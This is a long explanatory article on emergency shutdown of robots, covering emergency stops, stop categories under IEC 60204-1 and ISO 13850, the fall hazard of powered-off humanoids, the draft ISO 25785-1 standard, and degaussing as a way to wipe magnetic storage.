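# Kill switches for robots: magnetic erasure, remote wiping and the trade-offs of emergency shutdown

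## What it means to shut down a robot in an emergency

A kill switch shuts a machine down in an emergency, when the ordinary way of turning it off is too slow or does not work. Boats, treadmills, trains and petrol pumps have them. A kill switch is faster because it skips the orderly steps that protect the machine during an ordinary shutdown, and a panicking bystander must be able to use it. On robots, the term covers several different devices. The most common is the emergency stop, which halts hazardous movement after one human action, usually a push on a red button, and erases nothing. A hard kill switch shuts the robot down in a way that its own software cannot block, and in its strongest form nobody can reverse the shutdown. Some people want the same switch to also wipe the robot, which means making its stored data permanently unreadable.

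In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) reconstructs the death from preliminary data. The vehicle had stopped with its forks raised because its sensors had detected an obstacle, probably a strip of plastic wrap torn from a pallet. The man seems to have bent or knelt under the forks, outside the area the sensors covered, and pulled the plastic away. With the obstacle gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered its forks onto him. A colleague found him slumped over the machine, saw it start to move again, and ran to trigger the emergency stop.

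When the man reached under the forklift, it had only paused, and its program let it resume as soon as its sensors detected no obstacle. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers should trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so that the vehicle stays put until someone resets it by hand. In that warehouse, "turn it off" could have meant pausing the forklift, triggering an emergency stop or pulling the battery, and none of these necessarily lowers raised forks to the floor.

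### Stopped, locked, erased, destroyed

Shutting a robot down can have four results: the robot stops moving, it cannot start again, its data become unreadable, or its hardware is beyond repair. These results are largely independent, so a more drastic one does not necessarily include the milder ones.

An emergency stop halts a robot's movement, but people sometimes misjudge whether a robot can move. In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory started work on three robots without realising that only two of them were off. The third pinned him against a surface and dug its claws into his back and arm until another worker hit an emergency stop, according to two unnamed witnesses whose account Fortune (2023) relayed from The Information, a technology news outlet. An accidental input can also set a stationary robot moving. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*,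 describe the operator of a remote-controlled demolition machine who wore the controller at his waist. The machine had not been put in emergency-stop mode, and when he bumped the controller against it while shifting the power cable, it moved and pinned him to a wall.

A robot that cannot restart may still be in working order. An engineer blocked his iLife robot vacuum from sending usage data to its manufacturer; it ran for a while and then would not turn on. He traced the failure to a remote kill command, according to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, and got the vacuum running again with custom hardware and his own scripts. Engineers would class this as a hold, a reversible shutdown that stops the robot and keeps its memory intact. The forklift's emergency stop is also a hold, but a worker standing next to the forklift can release it, while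 the vacuum's hold is controlled remotely by a company.

Erasing a robot's data does not necessarily stop the robot. A running program sits in working memory, so a robot whose storage has just been erased can keep moving until it needs a file it can no longer read. Physical destruction does end controlled movement. Range-safety officers use it on rockets that leave their course, as they did with the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger, but the debris still falls to the ground. Destroying a robot also does not guarantee that its data is unreadable, because a memory chip the size of a fingernail can survive damage that would destroy any motor.

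### The parts of a robot

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the security researcher Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid that can move in 43 independent ways. A circuit board behind the chest plate holds the power electronics for the motors, an eight-core processor, working memory, a storage chip and a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. A shutdown affects each of these parts differently.

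How a robot's joint behaves without power depends on whether it has a brake. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a telepresence robot with two arms on a wheeled base. When the power is cut, mechanical brakes clamp every arm joint, but a person can still push the whole robot around on its base. Cutting the power also doesn't remove all the energy in a machine. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can hold hazardous energy, and a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop on a worker.

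Motor controllers are small circuits that turn commands into motor current and run their own programs. In the open-source research humanoid described in *AGILOped* (2025), the controller inside each motor stops that motor if the connection is lost for more than 100 milliseconds. This is a simple form of heartbeat, a regular "continue" signal whose absence makes the robot stop. Because the controller's program is separate, it is useful when the main computer crashes. However, someone could tamper with that program, and erasing the robot's main storage would not undo the change. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, treats the reprogramming of motor controllers as an attack and gives secure boot, a check at start-up that the software carries a valid signature, as the remedy.

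A robot's main computer runs many programs at once. On the G1, a master program launches the others in a fixed order, beginning with networking and software updates and ending with walking, speech and remote connections. It also supervises their restarts, so killing one misbehaving program may achieve very little. Lenz and colleagues went further because nobody was allowed to touch their robot during a competition run. Their software relaunches any program that exits, and a separate watchdog device reboots the computer if it hangs, returning the robot to operation in under a minute. Automatic restarts help a robot keep working but can interfere with an emergency shutdown, so Lenz and colleagues let the arms restart on their own only if nobody has triggered the manual emergency stop. They also fitted the robot with two stops. A wireless one holds the arms in position and cuts power to the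 base, while a button on the robot cuts the battery, which shuts down everything, including the computer.

Working memory, or RAM, holds what the robot is currently using, including running programs, the latest camera images, the estimate of its own posture and the keys it needs to read encrypted files. It loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Permanent storage keeps its contents without power and holds the operating system, settings, logs and usually the trained models. The G1's permanent storage is flash memory, which keeps data as trapped electric charge, so there is no magnetic pattern for degaussing (erasing magnetic storage with a strong magnetic field) to destroy.

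Removing a robot's battery in the middle of a job may erase the record of the unfinished task, but nearly everything a thief would want remains on the robot.

*Athena* (2026) reports tests of a radio emergency stop on a tracked rescue robot. The team switched it a thousand times in each of five settings, including through a building wall at 12 metres, and it worked reliably. In the worst case, the radio delay doubled the human reaction time. The receiver cuts power if no message arrives for 300 milliseconds, so a jammed or broken link also stops the robot. Cutting power by default is sensible for a slow tracked vehicle, but less so for a machine that falls over without power.

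The G1 has update software and keeps connections open to outside servers. A manufacturer that ships updates has its own copy of the software, and other robots of the same model carry it too, so wiping one robot removes only one copy. The Indian Express (2026), in an explainer on proposed kill switches for AI, describes the extreme case of systems that run across many data centres with backups and can't be shut down from a single point. A robot that gets its instructions from such a service can still be stopped at the motors, but the service will keep running.

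### From detection to recovery

Every kill switch relies on the same chain of events. Something detects a danger, a person or a circuit decides to shut the robot down, a signal triggers a physical action, the robot ends up in some state, and somebody then has to restore or retire it. Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such a chain around a G1 humanoid that carries small cubes in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives a time for each electrical and mechanical step.

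| Link | How it works in the Siemens cell | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone breaks a curtain of light beams across the open side (a person can also press an emergency stop) | 11 ms for the light curtain |
| Decision | A safety controller reads the input and runs its logic | 19–50 ms |
| Signal | A wireless message reaches the robot's computer | 35–59 ms in normal operation |
| Physical action | The balancing software brings the robot to a halt | 0.3–1.0 s |
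| Resulting state | The robot stands balanced, with its motors powered | Until reset |
| Recovery | An operator clears the cause and confirms at a control panel | No fixed time |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds. Nearly all of that is the physical halt, so faster electronics would hardly help. The safety standard they use assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers almost 1.8 metres before the robot stops, which is more than the depth of the cell.

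The chain can fail at any link, and failures at the first two have little to do with engineering quality. A detector can produce a false trip, a shutdown when there was no danger, or a missed trip, no shutdown when there was. False trips can also lead to missed shutdowns, because people nearby get used to harmless alarms. At the bottling plant, employees said that strips of plastic frequently set off the forklifts' alarms. A worker who has cleared dozens of harmless strips could plausibly start to skip the emergency stop, although the investigators do not say that this was the reason.

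Deciding that a robot needs to be shut down can be harder than detecting a fault in it. In early 2026, a dancing humanoid at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked tableware off a table. Three employees held on to it while it kept marching in place, and it stopped only when staff deactivated it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. The restaurant denied any malfunction and said the robot was performing its programmed movements in a tighter space than usual. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, relays an employee's account that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. If either account is right, the robot was running its program properly in the wrong place,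 and an automatic shutdown that looked for internal faults might well have found none. The staff could see the problem but had no quick way to send the shutdown signal.

The safe state after an emergency stop is the condition in which the robot is least likely to hurt anyone, and it differs by machine and task. For a factory arm, this usually means standing still with the power off, and the standard stop categories differ mainly in when the power is cut. A walking robot, however, falls without power. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds, and a safety engineer quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* warns that one could crush a person as it falls. As *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains, a walking robot needs a fallback program that keeps its balance and brings it to a stable posture, so its motors, sensors and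 software must keep working after the stop command. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with their robot in four ways, three times each, and it reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging but too few to rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand stops. The engineers also note that a stop during handling may leave the workpiece in an uncertain condition, though this matters little when the workpiece is a one-inch cube.

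The forklift death involved the last step in the chain, restarting. As far as the investigators could tell, the detector had registered an obstacle and the vehicle had halted. The flaw was that the forklift could start again once its sensor field was empty, even though an empty field did not rule out a man under the forks. In the Siemens cell, the stop latches, and movement cannot resume until a person confirms it.

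### Why some people want a wipe as well

An emergency stop leaves the robot's stored data intact, which is appropriate for an ordinary workplace accident. A wipe addresses a different danger, that someone unauthorized gets hold of the robot or the data it has recorded. Humanoids have been proposed for jobs such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, where they can be captured. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a person with physical access to a G1 could potentially extract its software and cryptographic keys. Stopping the robot does not prevent this and may even make it easier, because the robot is no longer moving.

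A robot can leak data without being stolen. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined sent audio, images, spatial data and the state of its motors to outside servers without asking for the user's explicit consent. Wiping the robot does not erase what it has already transmitted, so cutting the radio link early may do more to prevent such leaks than erasing the storage late.

The remaining motive is that the owner can no longer trust the software. An intruder who alters the code that runs first at start-up can bypass the security measures that load after it, and a plain restart would run the altered code again. The obvious remedy is to erase everything and install a clean copy, but if the erase command passes through the compromised computer, the intruder's code may be able to block it or fake its success. This is the argument for building a hard kill switch as a separate circuit. A wipe can also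 destroy evidence that a hold would preserve. The owner of the disabled vacuum worked out what had happened because a log inside it still contained the stop command, with a timestamp matching the moment the machine stopped working.

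## Stopping the robot's movement

The people around a robot are in danger until its limbs and wheels stop moving, whatever happens to its data. Over decades of work, engineers have mostly solved this problem for factory machines, but their solutions assume that the machine stays upright without electricity.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. The table uses the definitions in ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020), which covers the company's factory robot arms.

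| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Can it serve as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and hold it there | On | No |

A Category 0 stop switches off the motors, which often stops a robot more slowly than braking with them, because cutting power does not remove the speed the robot already has. The American standard NFPA 79 calls this an uncontrolled stop, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. A warehouse cart rolling freely at 1.5 metres per second would coast for more than 5 metres if friction slowed it by 0.2 metres per second every second. If its motors slowed it by 1.5 metres per second every second, it would stop within 0.75 metres.

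Cutting the power at once requires very little to work. Braking under power requires a working controller, and a broken controller may be why someone is pressing the button. According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a motor manual, the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine. By default, ABB sets the emergency stop on its arms to category 0 and the protective stops, which sensors can trigger without a human decision, to category 1.

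Category 2 keeps the power on, so the robot can resume work quickly and its electrical switches wear less. According to OSHA, sensors monitor the area around the stationary robot, and any movement there triggers an immediate stop. The robot may restart automatically if the system can confirm that no worker is in the area. The forklift's sensors could not confirm this.

Most modern motors get their current from a drive, an electronic unit that feeds them precisely timed pulses, so cutting the power rarely means opening one big switch. With safe torque off, a safety circuit blocks these pulses while the drive stays connected to the supply. Without the pulses, the motor can't produce any turning force. SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches this function to category 0 and a function called SS1-t to category 1. SS1-t slows the motor and then applies safe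 torque off after a set time. The timer runs out whether or not the machine has stopped, so if the time is too short, a category 0 stop begins before the motor has finished braking.

Safe torque off is common enough that IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the current edition of IEC 60204-1, added requirements for it. On a robot, it leaves dangerous voltage in the drive, so an electrician cannot treat the drive as disconnected. It also leaves the motor without turning force, so the motor cannot hold anything up.

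### Brakes that close when the power fails

Without brakes, a factory arm with a gearbox that turns easily would sag under its own weight as soon as safe torque off took effect. To prevent this, each joint has a spring-applied brake. A spring presses a friction disc against a plate, and an electromagnet pulls the two apart while the robot is running. When the current stops for any reason, the spring closes the brake. This happens without a computer detecting the failure, and software cannot keep the brake open once the current is gone. *Brake technology*, by the brake manufacturer Kendrion, describes these brakes as a way to hold an arm in position after a control or power failure.

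For an arm bolted to the floor, safe torque off and spring brakes together make a very good emergency stop. The bolts carry the arm's weight and the brakes lock its joints, so it stays in the position it had reached. OSHA says that electrically powered robots stop faster and more safely than pneumatic or hydraulic ones. The gripper has to be considered separately, because an electromagnet drops its load when it loses power.

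### The rules for the red button

A second standard, ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. Its current edition is *Safety of machinery* (2015). The stop must respond to a single human action, work at all times, and override all the machine's other functions except protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once triggered, it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Resetting it must not start the machine; the operator has to give a separate start command.

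An emergency stop must also halt hazardous movement without creating additional hazards. ISO lets designers choose the stop category, the braking rate and, if necessary, a fixed shutdown sequence. They may have to keep some equipment running, and ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by magnetism.

The designer must also ensure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button, a rule that gets less attention but is just as demanding. A frightened bystander has no time to work out whether the robot is carrying something or standing on a slope, so the designer has to account for such situations beforehand. However well the button works, the design fails this rule if pressing it is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

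ISO also requires that an emergency stop supplement fences, light curtains and other safeguards rather than replace them. It does not count an emergency stop as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician should isolate a machine's power before climbing in. By that rule, even the emergency stop that the forklift's manual called for would not have sufficiently protected someone under a raised load, though it would probably have saved the man's life.

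The button must normally stop the whole machine. Designers can divide a production line into sections if stopping everything would be dangerous or needlessly disruptive, but then people must be able to see which section each button controls. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025.

### What happens when a walking robot loses power

A bolted-down arm can meet these rules with a category 0 stop, but a walking humanoid generally cannot. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, argues that cutting the power leaves the robot unable to catch itself, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Bivans sells safety systems and so has an interest in making the old methods look inadequate, but his argument is physically sound.

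Consider a humanoid that weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall. To keep the calculation simple, treat it as a uniform rod that stands upright, loses power and topples around its feet without slipping. Its centre of mass starts 0.9 metres above the floor and ends roughly at floor level. The energy released is the mass times gravity times the height:

E = m × g × h = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

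All of this energy goes into rotation. A rod of length L that turns around one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3, a measure of how hard it is to spin, which here comes to 75.6 kg·m². Setting ½Iω² equal to 620 joules gives a rotation speed ω of about 4.0 radians per second. The head is 1.8 metres from the pivot, so just before impact it moves at:

v = ω × L = √(3 × g × L) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

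That is faster than the 5.9 metres per second of an object dropped from head height, because the lower parts of the rod pull the top down. Someone under the head would be hit about as hard as by a 23-kilogram weight dropped from 2.7 metres.

The mass cancels out of the formula for speed, so a lighter robot of the same height lands just as fast, though with less energy. At 90 kilograms, close to the weight of the heaviest humanoids mentioned earlier, the energy rises to about 800 joules. A robot half as tall would still hit the floor at about 5.1 metres per second.

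At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the same 70-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of 35 joules. Cutting the power to stop that movement makes the robot fall, which releases nearly 18 times as much energy. In most situations the fall is the greater danger, but it may be the lesser one if the robot is swinging a heavy tool at someone's head or its balance software is malfunctioning.

The rod is closer to a bad case than to a typical one. A real humanoid's knees would probably buckle, which changes the direction and speed of the fall, and friction in its gearboxes absorbs some of the energy. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the rod takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, which is enough time for an alert adult to step aside but probably not for someone looking the other way.

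### Kneeling, sitting and wider bases

Alternatively, the robot can lower itself before the power goes off. In a controlled descent, the motors work as brakes and absorb the energy that a fall would release all at once. Even a partial descent helps, because the remaining energy is proportional to the height of the centre of mass, so squatting until that height is halved also halves the energy.

A controlled descent can also fit the existing rules better than Bivans's talk of 20th-century standards might suggest. A robot that stops walking, kneels and then cuts its own power comes very close to performing a category 1 stop, and ISO 13850 explicitly allows a fixed shutdown sequence. A humanoid that stops and remains standing with its motors on, like the one in the Siemens cell, is closer to category 2, which is not allowed as an emergency stop.

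When a factory arm brakes under power, its controller has to slow a few motors. A humanoid that kneels to stop also relies on its sensors and balance software, and if either caused the emergency, the descent may fail too. Bivans proposes several layers of response, so that the robot slows down or changes its route well before it needs a full stop. That would make emergency stops rarer, but someone still has to decide what the robot does when the earlier layers fail.

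Manufacturers have started to build such responses. In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry did not even have a basic red button to stop a robot (Tech Briefs, 2025). She also said that no humanoid was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same objects. In September 2026, her company unveiled Digit 5. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Depending on what its sensors detect, it can also step out of the way or stand still. The video doesn't show how often the robot fails to notice someone, or whether it can still kneel while carrying its maximum load of 50 pounds.

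Another solution is to build a robot that does not need to balance. Lenz and colleagues put their 140-kilogram telepresence robot on a wheeled base of 90 by 62 centimetres because wheels are more efficient and stable on flat floors. If its centre of mass is 70 centimetres up, which is a guess, someone would have to tip it sideways by about 24 degrees before it fell over. The 1.8-metre rod from the calculation, standing on feet 25 centimetres long, would fall over at about 8 degrees. However, the wheeled robot can't climb stairs, and without wheel brakes it may roll away on a ramp.

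### How a real legged robot stops

Four-legged robots are more stable than two-legged ones, but stopping them safely is still a problem. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes two stops for the company's four-legged RBQ. A push button on the robot's rear puts all joints into "high damping". The joints then ignore commands and resist being moved but still give way, so the robot may sink to the floor. An emergency button in the control app cuts the power to all motors, and the company reserves it for critical situations.

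Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. The legs do not lock when the power is off, and the robot can still slide or roll on stairs or a slippery surface. Users should check its posture and the floor before approaching it from a safe direction. To recover the robot, the user turns the button to release it, commands a standing posture, then finds and fixes the cause before operating the robot again. ISO 13850 puts the inspection before the reset, which seems wiser because a robot with an unknown fault should not stand up.

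Rainbow Robotics also warns against using the button for everyday stops, because each use gives up controlled stability and can add risk. The advice is probably correct, but it shows how hard it is for a legged robot to satisfy the rule that nobody should have to think before pressing. A user who can press without hesitation on flat ground may have to consider whether the robot could fall on a colleague when it is halfway up a staircase.

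Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, and legged robots are getting fast. Taylor (2026), in *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now*, reports that a humanoid at the World Humanoid Robot Games in China beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds by two tenths of a second. Nobody had programmed it to stop, and it ran at full speed into a padded wall. At its average speed of about 10.7 metres per second, it would have needed more than 11 metres to stop, even if it could have braked at 5 metres per second squared without falling.

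### A safety standard for robots that can fall

In a report on humanoids, the engineering association IEEE (2025) noted that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable at rest. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry.

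ISO is working on a standard to fill these gaps, ISO 25785-1. Its title avoids the word "humanoid", partly because the industry cannot agree on what the word means. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, said in February 2026 that robots vary too much in their arms, legs and wheels, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The experts therefore grouped the machines by behaviour. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids.

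ISO currently lists the document at stage 30.20, which means committee members are being consulted on a committee draft. The wider enquiry among national standards bodies and the final approval come later. Franklin said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they aimed to publish around May 2028, three years after the project's approval. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, gives a similar timetable. Although three years is quick for a standard, it is slow for this industry. Agility, which had complained about the missing red button, already sells a robot that kneels.

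The finished standard will also leave out many robots that the public is likely to meet. It applies to industrial workplaces with no or restricted public access, so it would not cover the dancing humanoid in the Cupertino restaurant or a robot in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The standard will not be a law, although Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand compliance.

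### ThreeHalves, a robot with instructions for disabling it

ThreeHalves, a robot from the Californian startup Satyress Robotics, would probably fall outside the standard, but it has unusually physical safeguards against untrustworthy software. It has horns, four legs and a humanoid upper body, and an operator is supposed to steer it with a joystick from within sight, for example while it fells trees or searches rubble. Newsweek reported in July 2026 that the company's website explains how to disable the robot, and ChinaTechNews republished the story as *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026). The site describes fail-safe brakes, pins that lock the joints, and shared air reservoirs that a person can pierce to stop the robot.

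The reservoirs sit in the chest and on the back. If they lose pressure, pins lock every joint. Images on the company's website suggest that a knife or a gun would pierce them, according to The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*. The robot also has an ordinary emergency stop button on its stomach. A company representative told The Debrief that nobody can guarantee fault-free software or controls, and that piercing a reservoir locks the brakes from a distance without necessarily ruining the robot.

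The idea has a precedent in trains, which have used air brakes that close on a loss of pressure since the 19th century. The pins work on the same principle as a spring-applied brake, with air in place of electric current. The design would be a hard kill switch, since software cannot override a hole in the tank. It would also be a hold, because replacing the tank should bring the robot back and nothing erases its memory.

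The design leaves some risks unresolved. Locking the joints does not necessarily stop the robot's tool. The company shows the robot with a petrol chainsaw, which has its own engine, and anyone pressing the stomach button would be within reach of the saw. Locked legs keep a robot upright if all four feet are well placed, but if the pins engage mid-step, a machine that weighs 240 pounds and stands just under 7 feet tall could tip over. Shooting at a robot on a busy work site also endangers everyone behind it.

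Nobody can test these safety features yet. The company told The Debrief that it was still testing individual components, that the robot was not functional and that a commercial version was more than two years away. For now, ThreeHalves is a published design idea without evidence that piercing a tank works. Its most practical safety feature may be the optional larger horns, which stop the robot from fitting through ordinary doors and so keep it away from people even if every other safeguard fails.

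### Why erasing the storage does not stop the robot

All of these methods act on motors, joints or brakes. Erasing the robot's storage acts on none of them, and the running program survives in working memory. Suppose someone sends a wipe command to the warehouse cart while it is rolling at 1.5 metres per second. The motor controllers hold their latest instruction, which is to turn the wheels at a certain speed, and depending on their settings they may go on following it until they receive another one. If two seconds pass before the loss of data has any effect on the wheels, the cart travels:

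1.5 metres per second × 2 seconds = 3 metres

Braking adds to that distance. With the motor brakes from the earlier example, the cart would need 3.75 metres in total, compared with 0.75 metres if someone had simply stopped it.

The two-second delay is illustrative, and the true delay could be much longer. Motor controllers with a heartbeat cut-off of 100 milliseconds would limit the extra distance to 15 centimetres. But this only helps if the wipe stops the main computer from sending commands, because the cut-off will not trigger while the old program is still sending valid ones.

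On a walking robot, a wipe that takes effect quickly may be worse than one that doesn't. If the erasure crashes the balance software, the robot topples with the same 620 joules as if someone had cut its power, and the wipe may also have erased the program for a controlled descent. Anyone who wants both a stop and a wipe should therefore stop the robot first, bring it into a posture it can hold without power, and only then start the wipe. The stop also needs its own path to the motors, so that it still works if the wipe starts too early.

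## Erasing magnetic storage with a strong magnetic field

Once a robot has stopped safely, its owner can wipe its storage. If the robot records to a hard disk or magnetic tape, one option is degaussing, which requires no password and doesn't depend on the robot's software. According to Ontrack's *How does a degausser work?*, degaussing is especially useful when a hardware failure makes it impractical to overwrite the data. It has no effect on the flash memory that most robots use.

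### How a disk stores a bit

A hard disk contains spinning platters coated with a thin magnetic film. The film consists of tiny grains, each a magnet that can point in one of two directions. To write a bit, a head moves over the platter and applies a magnetic field that turns the grains in one small region the same way. The sequence of regions and the boundaries between them represent the zeros and ones.

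These regions are extremely small. At a density of one trillion bits per square inch, a round figure for a modern disk, each bit occupies:

(25.4 mm)² ÷ 10¹² ≈ 645 square nanometres

Each bit on the platter occupies an area equal to a square about 25 nanometres wide, roughly 1/3,000 the width of a human hair. A hammer blow that bends the platter leaves almost all the bits unchanged. The drive will no longer run, but a laboratory with the right microscope may still be able to read parts of the surface.

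### Coercivity and the hysteresis loop

A disk can store data because its magnetic grains stay magnetised in the same direction after the writing field is removed. Engineers plot this behaviour as a hysteresis loop, with the applied field on the horizontal axis and the material's magnetisation on the vertical axis.

A strong field pointing right magnetises every grain in that direction, and the material's magnetisation reaches its maximum, known as saturation. When the field falls back to zero, the magnetisation drops only slightly, and the remaining magnetisation stores the information. If the field then grows in the opposite direction, little changes at first. Then grains flip in large numbers, and the magnetisation passes through zero. A still stronger field saturates the material in the new direction. Repeating the process in reverse traces the other half of the loop.

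The US National Security Agency defines coercivity as the field needed to bring a saturated magnetic material back to zero magnetisation, and measures it in oersteds (NSA, 2015). In air, a field of one oersted corresponds to one gauss, and 10,000 gauss make one tesla. A disk with a coercivity of 5,000 oersteds therefore reaches zero magnetisation in a field of half a tesla.

A field equal to the coercivity is too weak to erase a disk. It reduces the average magnetisation to zero by flipping about half of the grains, but the grains that are harder to flip could preserve a faint copy of the old pattern. A degausser's field therefore has to exceed the coercivity by a wide margin.

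### A fading field or a single pulse

One way to erase magnetic data is to apply an alternating field that starts strong and gradually fades. For example, if a tape's grains flip at anything between 1,000 and 3,000 oersteds, a first swing of 6,000 oersteds is strong enough to flip them all. Each later swing points the opposite way and is 10 per cent weaker. The seventh, at about 3,190 oersteds, is the last that can flip a grain with a threshold of 3,000. The eighth, at about 2,870, can still flip a grain with a threshold of 2,800, and leaves it pointing the opposite way to the first grain. By the time the field has faded, small differences between neighbouring grains, unrelated to the data, have left them pointing in opposite directions.

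The alternative is to apply one strong field in a single direction. If it turns all the grains the same way, the boundaries between bits disappear, and the uniformly magnetised surface contains as little information as a random one. Wang, Ju and Gage (2019) describe both methods in *Method and apparatus for degaussing heat-assisted magnetic recording media*, a patent held by the disk manufacturer Seagate. They also propose applying a very strong field in the plane of the disk. The grains on modern disks normally point up or down, so this field tips them flat, and when it is removed they return to pointing up or down more or less at random.

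### Why the disk cannot be used again

Degaussing a disk erases both the owner's files and the servo data, which are magnetic markers written during manufacture that tell the drive where its head is. The head reads these markers constantly to stay on a track far too narrow to find by mechanical precision alone. Wang and colleagues note that only the manufacturer can restore them. After degaussing, a robot needs a new disk before it can load its software again.

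The loss of the servo data also makes it difficult to check the result, since the drive can no longer read its own platters. A dead drive is therefore not proof of erasure. The current US guidance is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), published by the standards agency NIST. According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, degaussing can ruin a newer disk with high coercivity and still leave its data in place. Blancco, another erasure-software company, quotes the guidance as no longer counting degaussing as a "destroy" technique, the most thorough category. Both companies profit when customers stop degaussing, but the warning has a physical basis, because a field can be strong enough to damage a drive's delicate head but too weak to flip the grains on its platters.

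### Three kinds of degausser

Coil degaussers are the simplest type. Alternating current runs through copper wire wound around a steel core, creating a magnetic field that weakens at the tape as the operator draws it away. The coil gets very hot, so it can run only for limited periods and larger models need fans, according to GlobalSpec's *Degaussers and Demagnetizers Information*. Data Destroyers, a company that sells erasure services, says coils cannot produce a field strong enough to erase hard disks.

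Capacitor-discharge machines get around this by using a lot of power for a very short time. SEM's *Degausser Technology* explains that they store charge in large capacitors, then release it all at once into a coil around the disk. CyberSecTools' product listing, *Garner TS-1XT Degausser*, gives a pulse of at least 20,000 gauss that lasts less than 50 milliseconds and can be repeated every 15 seconds. Other models can take longer to charge; Data Destroyers gives a range of 10 to 70 seconds. That wait is unimportant in an office but could be too long while someone is carrying a robot away.

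The energy involved is considerable. A chamber that just holds a desktop hard disk measures about 15 by 10 by 2.5 centimetres, or 0.000375 cubic metres. The energy in a magnetic field of strength B and volume V is B²V/2μ₀, where μ₀ is a constant of about 1.257 × 10⁻⁶. For a field of 3 tesla:

E = 3² × 0.000375 ÷ (2 × 1.257 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1,340 joules

This energy is more than twice the 620 joules that a 70-kilogram humanoid releases when it falls over. The capacitors must store even more, because the field extends beyond the chamber and the coil turns part of the energy into heat.

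Permanent-magnet degaussers need no electricity to produce their field. The operator moves the disk between two blocks of rare-earth magnet, usually in a drawer. The magnets are always on, so they need heavy shielding, and Ontrack's *Secure deletion of data* says most of these machines are so big that they have to stay in one place. SEM says electromagnetic machines tend to be lighter and cheaper for the same rating.

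Degaussers can lose strength without any visible sign. According to NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), a hard knock or a temperature above 48.9°C permanently weakens a permanent-magnet degausser, and pulse degaussers degrade gradually with use. The agency therefore tells its staff to test both kinds before every session. A degausser built into a robot might go unused for years before an emergency, when it would have to work on the first attempt.

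### What the NSA requires

The NSA evaluates degaussers for destroying classified data and publishes a list of those that pass. It accepts a machine for evaluation only if it produces at least 30,000 gauss in all areas of the chamber (NSA, 2021). Full coverage matters because a field is rarely uniform, and a platter that passes through a weak corner could keep part of its data. After degaussing, the signal from every part of the disk that held data must be as weak as the random background noise of the magnetic film.

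The threshold applies to new evaluations, and older machines on the list are weaker. New Equipment Digest's *Hard Drive Degaussers and Crushers Meet NSA Data Destruction Standards* describes a listed model rated at 20,000 gauss, which is still four times the coercivity of a 5,000-oersted disk.

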